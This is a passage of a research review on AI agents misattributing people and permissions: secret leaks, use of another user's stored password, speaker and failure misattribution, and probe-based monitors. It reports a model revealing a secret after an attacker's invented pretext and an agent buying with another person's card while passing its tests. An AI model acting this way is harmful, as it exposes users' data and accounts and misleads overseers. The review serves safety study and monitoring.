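With only one speaker in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked secrets about half as much, but the other three models leaked more. If models leaked mainly because they confused one speaker with another, all four should have leaked less. The prompt still listed the authorized people, so a model could have wrongly treated the attacker as one of them, but it could not have mixed up two speakers.

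Fan and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. Their system gives each user a separate context, then blocks any reply containing a secret that the user isn't allowed to see. Before the blocking step, the DeepSeek model leaked secrets in 6.8% of cases, even though no context contained another user's messages.

Some leaks are clearly failures at the third step. In one of Yang and colleagues' transcripts, Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the right rule to the right person and then broke it. It refused an unauthorized request, but after the attacker invented a reason, it revealed a secret session ID while still saying that it couldn't allow direct access.

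Misbinding may matter more in the meetings. When a single organizer answered for everyone from their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But the model also no longer had to negotiate, so the gap probably overstates the effect of keeping track of people.

The cause of a scheduling failure can be hard to identify. In one case, Rupert said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B booked the meeting for 10:30, which suited several others, and told Rupert that 10:30 worked for him too. The model may have attributed someone else's availability to Rupert, or it may have ignored his objection to finish the task.

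### Who may be told what

A permission can also cover who may hear something. To respect it, an agent has to connect a fact to the people who may know it and notice who can read a message before sending it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents. Each agent has facts that the others need and facts that it must keep to itself. It can write to everyone or send a private message.

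In one scenario, a manager, a human resources (HR) agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The manager asks finance about a policy that HR is responsible for. HR then reveals in the public channel that a particular employee is on protected leave.

The benchmark scores four things: whether agents share what they should, whether they ask the right agent for what they need, how quickly they get it, and how often they leak. The leak rate is

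min(V/P, 1),

where V is the number of leaks and P the number of private facts in the scenario. Two leaks in a scenario with ten private facts give a rate of 0.2. A leak is either an agent publicly revealing a fact that it must withhold, or any message that gives a fact to an agent who must not learn it.

With a basic prompt, the rate was 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, 9.2% for GPT-4o, 8.1% for GPT-5 and 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's low rate means little, because its conversations usually ended after two or three rounds. GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the models, 0.62 out of 1 on all four measures combined, with an extra prompt for analysing the other agents' intentions before each message. People who played five of the scenarios scored 0.84 and leaked nothing. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

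Some of these leaks can't be misbindings, because the agents never see the list of facts that each of the others must not learn. An agent may therefore reveal one without knowing it was forbidden. In many cases, though, the agent's own instructions would have required it to withhold the fact. It may then have attached "may share" to the wrong fact, overlooked who could read the message, or ignored the rule. The leak rate counts all these errors together. The model that judged the conversations also tended to count harmless mentions of a topic as leaks, and human reviewers agreed with 82% of its privacy decisions.

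When agents failed to ask a question properly, they never asked it in 79.8% of cases, asked the wrong person in 10.3%, and used the wrong channel in 9.9%. Every agent had a list showing which role knew about which subject, so asking the wrong person may be a misbinding, but this accounts for at most about a tenth of the failures.

An experiment with GPT-4o gives better evidence that distinguishing between people matters. YS and colleagues had the model keep notes during the conversation. It leaked at a rate of 7.1% when the notes covered its own plans and 2.7% when they covered what each of the other agents knew and wanted, with the same space for notes in both cases. The second kind of notes may have helped the model link facts to people, or may simply have reminded it that others were reading.

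### Using someone else's password

The closest test of misplaced permissions concerns passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies agents that serve many people and keep notes about all of them in a shared memory. If a note from a session with Alice contains her password, the agent might later use it while working for Bob.

The tests ran in AppWorld, a simulated environment where 99 users have accounts with services such as Amazon and Gmail. In each test, one of the current user's passwords in the agent's notes was replaced with somebody else's. The password worked, so the agent could act in the other person's account. Only the wording of the notes changed between tests. The table shows in how many of 35 runs each model acted in the other person's account.

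| Wording of the notes | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note on an earlier session, without an owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
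| The same note, with the owner's name in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row provides little evidence about binding, because the agents had no clear statement of who owned the records and made a reasonable guess. A heading described the records as coming from "my previous sessions", and only an unfamiliar username suggested that one of them belonged to someone else.

The second row differs because the owner's name was present, so an agent that used the password anyway had either failed to connect the name to it or disregarded the connection. The warning that earlier sessions were sometimes for other users reduced DeepSeek's count from 23 to 1, so DeepSeek could evidently make the connection when warned. The warning barely helped gpt-oss-120b, so its failures could more plausibly be true misbindings.

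Naming the owner within the sentence worked far better. Across two sets of tasks, adding the name this way to otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. Word order might explain part of its advantage over a name at the end, because the vectors at a password can include the owner's name only if the name comes first. Nobody has looked inside these models to check, and the two formats also differ in other ways.

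So and colleagues also separated misuse from harm:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used | exposed) × P(changed | used).

With unlabelled records, every DeepSeek run had another person's password in its context. The agent used the password in 31 of 35 runs and altered that person's account in 10 of those 31. The probability of harm was therefore 10/35, or about 29%. In one run with the owner's name at the end, DeepSeek bought the earbuds its user wanted with the other person's saved card. The run passed all nine of the task's official tests.

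These rates come from a situation designed to cause mistakes. In a more ordinary shared memory, searches turned up someone else's password for 84.7% of the services a task required, yet DeepSeek used one in at most 3 of 60 runs. Adding the user's own password next to the wrong one reduced misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and 0 for Claude Sonnet 5, so similar entries don't seem to have interfered much with each other.

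When So and colleagues labeled the other person's password with the current user's name, most of the misuse returned. As with Ben's false display name, the agents had relied on an incorrect name to match the password to a user.

Agents can also apply one user's preferences to another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes coding agents that adopted another user's naming convention and broke the current user's rule. Each preference was labeled with its user, and the prompt included an instruction that other users' rules must not override the current user's. These errors could be misbindings, but an agent could also have matched the convention to the right user and used it anyway.

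### Asking before acting

Most of these experiments record only what the agent did. To find out why, researchers could stop the agent just after Ben's message arrives and make two copies of it. They would ask one copy who sent the message and what that person is allowed to do, and let the other handle the request. They need separate copies because the questions might remind an agent to check a permission it would otherwise have overlooked.

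| Answers from the first copy | Action by the second copy | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who may only read | Deletes the files | It ignored the rule or never checked it. |
| Ben, who may delete | Deletes the files | It gave Ana's permission to Ben. |
| Ana, who may delete | Deletes the files | It attributed Ben's message to Ana. |

A model's answers vary, so the researchers would need many pairs of copies. They would also need to repeat the test with the names and permissions swapped. Otherwise, a model that treats everyone as allowed to delete files would appear to have misbound Ana's permission.

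The agent's action can also reveal whose permission it used. Suppose Ana may delete drafts, Carla may delete recordings, and Ben may delete nothing. Ben asks the agent to empty the drafts and recordings folders. An agent that ignores permissions would empty both, while one that has given Ben Ana's permission would delete only the drafts. If Ana and Carla then swapped permissions, the second agent would delete only the recordings.

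## Can overseers rely on a model's account of who said and did what?

After an agent deletes the wrong files, an overseer has to find out what happened and who was responsible. Overseers rarely have time to read every message and listen to every meeting, so they rely on a transcript, a summary or an agent's notes, often written by a model. If the model has attributed one person's words to another, even a careful overseer may blame the wrong person.

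Suppose that Ben says in a meeting, "The backup has finished, so we can delete the old files." Ana says nothing. An agent that takes notes for the team deletes the files, and the backup turns out to be incomplete. Ben's remark could become Ana's at any of three stages:

1. **Transcript.** Software turns the recording into text and labels each line with a speaker. If it confuses the two voices, the line appears under Ana's name.
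2. **Summary.** The transcript names Ben, but the model that summarizes it writes, "Ana confirmed that the backup had finished."
3. **Judgement.** The summary names Ben too, but a model that drafts the incident report writes that Ana approved the deletion, perhaps because she is the one with permission to delete files.

The errors in the summary and the report are misbindings, because the right name was in the text. The error in the transcript is acoustic. If it happens, the later models can bind every statement to the name given in their input and still blame Ana. The overseer, who sees only the report, can't tell these cases apart.

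### Mistaking one voice for another

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. Assistants misidentified who was speaking and who was being spoken to. In homes, care settings and shared cars, they linked one person's conversation history to another person. In group conversations, they merged the beliefs of several participants. Voice assistants also mistook people nearby for their user, which could let a bystander change a request or access the user's information. The review doesn't estimate how common these errors are.

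*MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors with 2,300 multiple-choice questions about recordings of phone calls, meetings, podcasts and films. The three wrong options in each question are a statement that fits another speaker, an invented statement, and "unknown", so a model's wrong choice indicates which type of error it made. The table shows three of the nine models' results on the second tier of questions, which cover topics such as speakers' roles and how they respond to each other.

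| Model | Accuracy | Wrong speaker | Invented | "Unknown" | No valid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| MiMoAudio | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The 0.53 and 0.67 are most likely shares of each model's wrong answers, since Sun and colleagues present them as a breakdown of its errors. They can't be shares of all answers, because MiMoAudio got only 36% of these questions wrong and Gemini only 16%. But the paper doesn't state the denominator, and the four error types add up to only 0.86 for MiMoAudio and 0.87 for Gemini.

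If these percentages are shares of wrong answers, MiMoAudio chose the wrong speaker in about 19% of all its answers and Gemini in about 11%. Gemini, the stronger model, therefore made fewer of these errors, but they made up a larger share of its wrong answers. The larger share matters to an overseer because a wrong name, unlike "unknown", looks the same in a record as a right one.

Models may also guess the speaker from what was said. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced one utterance in recordings of real conversations with a synthetic version in another participant's voice. They then asked models which remark came from the same person as a given remark. The swap changed the right answer but not the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly for 96.2% of the original recordings, but got both versions right only 47.6% of the time. A model that guesses in this way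 could credit Ben's remark about the backups to Ana because she usually looks after them. Training can reduce this kind of guessing. A much smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained on swapped voices got both versions right 70.8% of the time.

All these models worked from audio, so their errors don't show how often a model confuses people when its input text names every speaker correctly.

### When every message has the right name

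Written chats remove the acoustic problem, but a reader still has to work out whom a message is for. An incident report that quotes "Go ahead and delete them" is of little use unless it also shows who was told to do it. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, gave GPT-4o hand-made transcripts of three-person discussions with the speakers labelled. The model had to name the person the last speaker was addressing, or answer "nobody in particular". It was right 80.9% of the time, but always answering "nobody in particular" would have scored 80.6%. It identified only nine of the 75 remarks addressed to one person. GPT-4o is an old model, and the human annotators could see where people were looking, so the result is weak evidence about how well current models read a chat.

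Long histories add another difficulty, because many assistants search a memory system instead of rereading months of messages for each question. The system extracts short facts from the messages and stores them. Owolabi (2026), in *SocialMemBench*, points out that these systems typically assume a single user. They may store one person's statement about another under the speaker, and they may let a group's decision overwrite one member's objection. If Ben writes that Ana is happy to delete the files and Ana objects, the memory might record that the team agreed.

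Owolabi tested this with 1,031 questions about the chats of 43 invented groups, each with 4 to 30 members. Every message had its sender's name. Four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 out of 1 when GPT-4o-mini answered from what they had stored. The same model scored 0.370 when it read the whole conversation, so the memory had lost or hidden much of what it needed. A simple change, indexing each fact by the person it was about, raised the score on attribution questions to 0.78, compared with 0.25 to 0.46 for the other systems. Owolabi chose GPT-4o-mini because it is too weak to make up for a faulty memory by reasoning, but the gap remained with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

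*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on questions about workplace channels, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best memory system averaged 46.0% overall and 27.1% on questions about decisions that had changed. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 43.2%, matching or beating most of the memory systems. This may be because it returns the original messages with the names still attached. The scores are lower than they would be in ordinary use because the benchmark includes only questions that a baseline search system had failed to answer.

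### A memory that separates speaker from subject

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built to preserve these distinctions. The system keeps two records. The first contains every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel, and is written without a language model. The second contains facts that a model has derived from the messages, with separate fields for each fact's source and owner. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. Each fact links to the messages that support it, and the system adds new versions of a fact without deleting old ones.

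The table compares the system with the best of the other memory and search methods, using two language models. The figures are percentages of correct answers. EverMemBench, the third test, consists of workplace conversations among many people.

| Test | SpeakerMem-R1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best alternative | SpeakerMem-R1 with GPT-5.6-luna | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | 47.9 | 44.6 (BM25) | 42.7 | 46.2 (BM25) |
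| SocialMemBench | 69.2 | 56.8 (A-MEM) | 64.4 | 61.3 (HippoRAG) |
| EverMemBench | 61.9 | 52.5 (BM25) | 60.0 | 57.6 (HippoRAG) |

Some of the advantage with DeepSeek comes from reporting the better of two settings on each test. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search did better on GroupMemBench. SocialMemBench was the only test with conversations short enough for the models to read in full, and when they did, DeepSeek scored 69.4% and GPT-5.6-luna scored 71.3%. Still, accuracy fell on all three tests when Zheng and colleagues removed either the original messages or the derived facts, so both contributed.

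Even at the best of these scores, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, but many of the errors were probably not misbindings. Owolabi cites a result from EverMemBench on questions that require combining several messages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 26.5% correctly when given the full conversation and 88.4% when given only the relevant passages, so the main problem on those questions was finding the evidence. SpeakerMem-R1 also relies on the speaker labels being right, so if a transcript credited Ben's remark to Ana, it would preserve the error.

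### Which agent caused the failure?

When several agents work on one task, an overseer may also ask a model which of them made it fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a benchmark for this called Who&When. It looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the log of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ^(i,t) be the run that would have resulted if agent i had acted correctly at step t and the later steps had followed from that. The benchmark asks for the agent i and the step t with the smallest t for which

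Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

Suppose one agent copies the wrong price from a website at step 2, a second calculates the total at step 5, and a third reports it at step 6. The error becomes visible in the third agent's report, but correcting step 2 would have fixed it, so the correct attribution is to the first agent at step 2.

The benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, whose logs can be over 100 steps long. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

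Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the right step, but accuracy was only 14.2%.

Newer models are much better at this. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model turns each log into a graph of which later work reused which earlier work. A second model follows the links back from a suspicious point, and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. The table shows percentages for judges that were not given the right answer to the task. CHIEF is an earlier method that also turns logs into graphs.

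| Judge | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

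The last row was the best published result for the generated systems in August 2026. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported higher step accuracy than its comparison methods in five settings from Who&When and LongRCA, a newer benchmark of long runs. But in the table's results, even a strong judge blames the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

Few of these errors are likely to be misbindings. Each step in the log includes the name of the agent that acted, so a judge that finds the right step can read off the name. The hard part is deciding which mistake mattered. In the example with the price, a judge could correctly note what each agent did and still blame the third one because the judge never traced the wrong total back to the website.

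Verdicts that are unreliable individually can still be useful in aggregate. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. A developer could reasonably start repairs there, but it would be less reasonable to use a single verdict to decide who has to pay for a particular loss.

### High scores without checking the log

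Expert labels are slow to produce and can be disputed, so some 2026 benchmarks use deliberately inserted errors instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro takes successful runs, inserts an error at one step, and keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes identifying the cause of failure in the single-agent runs as nearly solved and tests only on the multi-agent ones.

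Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that a high score on such a benchmark may mean little. They trained a simple classifier that uses the words of one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, evidently because inserting the errors had left traces in the wording. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no training on the benchmark, found 56 to 59% of the errors.

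Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned another shortcut, which was to look for the point where the agent's written reasoning stopped. In almost every run, it stopped at the planted error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9. An organization that chose its automated auditor by benchmark score would have picked one of the fine-tuned models.

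A benchmark's scoring method can also hide a model's bad judgement. In Aegis, another benchmark in the same study, the model must name every agent that made an error. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations. It scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, but blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2%.

Some failures have no single culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to identify, or many individually reasonable actions together cause harm. Better records can help in the first two cases. In the third, only the group as a whole can be held responsible, so a judge that must always name one agent will blame one that acted reasonably.

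### Fifty attributions in one report

A report on a long incident may attribute dozens of statements and actions. Suppose it contains 50 attributions, and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Nearly two thirds of such reports would contain at least one error, even though each attribution looks very reliable. For a 95% chance that a whole report is right, each attribution would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

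Real errors are not independent, because one cause can affect many attributions. If the transcription software swaps Ana's and Ben's labels, everything they say afterwards is attributed to the wrong person. A mistaken note in an agent's memory can reappear in every report that draws on it. A model that guesses the speaker from the content of a statement will make the same kind of guess each time.

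In an extreme case, the software swaps the labels throughout 2% of meetings and makes no other errors. Each attribution is still right with probability 0.98, but 98% of reports contain no errors and the other 2% are wrong about everything Ana and Ben said. Checking any one of their attributions against the recording is enough to detect a complete swap, whereas checking five of a report's 50 attributions finds a single stray error only 10% of the time.

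Asking a second model to review the report may not help, because that model could read the same faulty transcript or have the same bias. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested chains of agents in which a defect, such as a missing document, entered at one link. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link for missing documents in 95% of cases, wherever the problem had started. It almost never left the origin blank, although it could have. Identifying one of five equally likely links takes about 2.3 bits of information. GPT-4.1 Mini's answers carried only 0.046 bits about the true origin, while a Claude model's carried 0.715. Several copies of GPT-4.1 Mini would usually agree, but their agreement would reveal almost nothing about who was at fault.

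### What a software log can settle

A log kept by the harness can address many of these worries. The harness can record which account sent each message and which agent made each tool call, without any model having to remember or infer it. If a summary credits Ben's message to Ana, the log still lists the message under Ben's account. The log can also reveal when a model has credited its own words to the user. For written messages, the log largely establishes who sent what, provided that somebody checks it.

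Logs don't contain everything an incident report has to cover. A log identifies an account but not the person using it, and a faulty harness can write the wrong label. A remark made aloud in a meeting has no account attached to it. The logs in Who&When had the correct name for every agent, but the judges still often blamed the wrong one. Few people will read a 10,000-line log to check a one-paragraph summary.

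Different parts of a report therefore need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Which account sent the message? | The harness's log |
| Who was typing or speaking? | Login records or the original recording |
| What had the agent read before it acted? | A saved copy of its context at that step |
| Who authorized the action? | The messages and the permissions in force at the time |
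| What caused the failure? | A rerun with the suspected step corrected, where this is possible |

Ordinary logs often lack the third item. TraceElephant, another benchmark of failed runs, includes it for every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In Ben's case, that item would show whether the agent read his remark under his own name or Ana's.

A model can still draft the report, as long as each attribution links to the message or recording behind it. A reviewer can then check the few attributions that decide the outcome, such as the claim that Ana approved the deletion, instead of a random sample. Auditors should also be able to record the cause as undetermined, and should test whether the model ever does so.

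A model can get every name right in its report and still assign responsibility badly. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being blameworthy. Ben's remark helped cause the deletion, but he believed what he said, and the agent could have checked the backup. People can also be blamed for failures they could not have prevented, a risk that *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes for the human operators of automated systems. Ana faces that risk. She said nothing in the meeting, but she is the only person the records list as having permission to delete the files.

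## Can binding errors be detected and repaired?

Checking a report against the logs can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted. It would be better to catch a misbinding before the agent acts. How feasible this is depends partly on whether a model that answers wrongly still has the right binding in its activations. If it does, a monitor could read the binding and perhaps correct the answer. Otherwise, someone has to supply the information again.

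### Wrong answers with the right binding inside

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for such bindings in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight nouns, each paired with an action word, and 64 random tokens as noise. The model had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

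For each model, Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the right action word from the residual stream at the last token. They used separate sets of 200 prompts to train the probe, choose the layer, and test it. Guessing among the eight action words in a prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. On prompts that the model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points better than guessing. They call an error a *legible failure* if a probe can still read the right binding.

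The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors. The probe did best on OPT-1.3B, at 65%, and no better than guessing on the weakest models. When the probe failed, the binding may have been missing, or the probe may have been unable to read it. The results also depend on the experimental setup. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 64% of the model's errors, but a separate implementation with six pairs reached 95% (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*).

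A probe might beat the baseline without reading any binding, for instance by favouring the last word in the list. To test this, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that relied only on which words were present, or on their order, would make the same prediction every time and be right once in eight. The probe's predictions changed with the noun, and its accuracy was 0.371 above the baseline on average. In a replication with four pairs, the probe predicted the new noun's action word 73 to 87% of the time and the original noun's 10 to 13% of the time.

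These results don't show that the model loses the binding on its way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It therefore always answers A, even though the right answer can be worked out from B's score. On Pythia-1.4B's errors, they found that a classifier trained on the model's final internal state did no better than one trained on its scores for the candidate words. They had few training examples, so they could have missed a small difference.

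### Detecting errors by disagreement

If the probe and the model disagree, one of them must be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn this into a score. Let p be the probe's confidence in its own answer. Then

c = p if the probe and the model agree, and c = −p if they disagree.

Suppose a probe assigns a 90% probability to Ben having read-only access, but the model's output states that he is allowed to delete files. The score is −0.9, which indicates a likely error.

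*AUROC* measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The disagreement score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, while the AUROC of the probe's confidence alone was only 0.003 higher. But the disagreement score's advantage shrank to 0.025, too small to distinguish from chance, against a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidate words. A developer could calculate that measure without reading any activations.

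Studies of errors in general also suggest that a model's internal state adds little if a probe only predicts whether an answer is right. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, a classifier could predict a model's errors as well from another model's internal states as from that model's own. Such a classifier may mostly detect that a question is hard. The disagreement score uses more specific information, because the probe has to identify the attribute it reads.

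### Steering the model towards the right binding

Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe to change the model's answer. For each action word, they averaged the activations from training prompts where that word was right. If the probe and the model disagreed on a new prompt, they changed the vector h at the last token to

h + 0.5‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖,

where μ_probe and μ_model are the averages for the probe's word and the model's word. This pushes h towards the probe's answer by half of h's own length, and the remaining layers then run as usual. The method doesn't need to know the right answer, and does nothing when the probe and the model agree.

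The method was tested on eight models, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like noise. Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% |
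| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% |

Pushes of the same size in random directions repaired only 2 to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction mattered. In DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct word repaired only 18%, which means a better probe would have helped little at that point in the model.

As the last column shows, steering made more than a third of Qwen2.5-1.5B's right answers wrong. The model's accuracy still rose, but an agent repaired this way would sometimes email the wrong person when it would otherwise have chosen the right one. The most accurate model gained less than one percentage point. Pausing the agent when there is a disagreement seems safer than overwriting its answer.

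The method also depends on bindings that stay the same. When a later instruction replaced a binding, or a binding applied only within a stated part of the text, the probe did little better than guessing on Pythia-1.4B's errors. In the boxes task, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified an object's original location 54 to 87% of the time but its current location at most 29% of the time. This fits the evidence that models combine changes only when a question requires it. A monitor with the same weakness might report that Ben still has access that an administrator has withdrawn. Changes may need more specific repairs, such as erasing the removal tag, which restored many missing objects in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

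### From separate words to statements

An overseer monitoring an agent would want a list of everything the model has bound together, so a probe that answers one question about one noun isn't enough. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) produce such a list for short passages about two people. Their *propositional probes* turn the activations of Tulu-2-13B into statements such as "Bob lives in Thailand".

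The first step uses separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods. At each token, each probe outputs one item from its list or nothing. On the passage about Alice and Bob, these probes would find two names and two countries, but not which person lives in which country.

To pair them, the method compares the tags in the binding subspace. In the invented example from Feng and Steinhardt's account, France's tag is 1 and Thailand's is −1. If Alice's tag is 1 and Bob's is −1, multiplying Thailand's tag by each person's gives −1 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so the method outputs "Bob lives in Thailand". The real subspace has 50 dimensions out of 5,120, and the similarity between tokens s and t is

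d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t,

where z_s and z_t are the vectors at the two tokens, the columns of U are the directions of the subspace, and S contains their weights.

Finding the subspace was the hard part. Feng and Steinhardt's averages did not show how a person's tag corresponds to a country's. The new method takes a passage with two people and works backwards:

1. Move both people's tags to the midpoint between them, and do the same with the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of 0.5.
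2. Add a small vector x to the first person and y to the first country. Subtract the same vectors from the second person and country.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right answers. It should rise above 0.5 if x and y work together as matching tags.

The second derivative H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF summarizes which directions match, and a standard decomposition of H gives U and S. The researchers found the resulting subspace using passages with only two people, but it also worked for exchanging tags in passages with three.

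Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations, each containing six facts. They calculated the score by dividing the number of correct statements reported by the number of statements that were either correct or reported. If a probe reports six statements and five are right, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71, because the six facts and the one wrong statement make seven.

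| Passages | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Short stories that begin "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer falsely in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes stayed mostly right when the model's answers did not. But in the second and fourth rows, the model answered falsely because of an instruction or extra training, not because it was confused about who lived where. These results are therefore better evidence that probes can catch false answers than that they can catch misbindings. The probes also got all six facts right in only 55% of the stories and 26% of the ordinary Spanish translations.

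A test of gender bias comes closer to misbinding. In one passage, the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A model may still say that the CEO is male. The probes were also biased, but less than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model binds the facts and how it answers questions about them. If a stereotype has changed the binding, a probe will read the incorrect binding.

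The method also has trouble when a passage includes more people. With three, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, which would be a serious problem in a busy group chat.

### What researchers have built since

Dai and colleagues suggest using their grid of people and relations as a monitor. In the gender test, they predicted the person's index from the vector at words such as "female" with 95% accuracy when the passage fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. Both figures are higher than the averages reported for propositional probes. In ordinary documents, they could find the same signal when the text resembled the examples they had trained on. An agent's context, full of messages and tool results, may not resemble those examples.

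Another monitoring proposal uses the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. To be useful, such a monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse to test whether the workspace shows who does what to whom.

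In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a probe on the whole residual stream identified a person's role 98 to 99% of the time. A probe on the workspace was right 57 to 59% of the time, no better than one on a random part of the residual stream with the same number of dimensions. A monitor that reads only the workspace could therefore report "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who is deceiving whom. The workspace may still matter for binding in some models. In Gemma 3 27B, removing its ten most active directions at the person's name lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%.

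The high score for the residual stream also calls for caution. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the same token fell to about 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to how they set up the probe. Whatever the reason, a probe that works for some pairs, such as doctors and nurses, may fail for others, such as drivers and passengers.

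### When a near-perfect score means little

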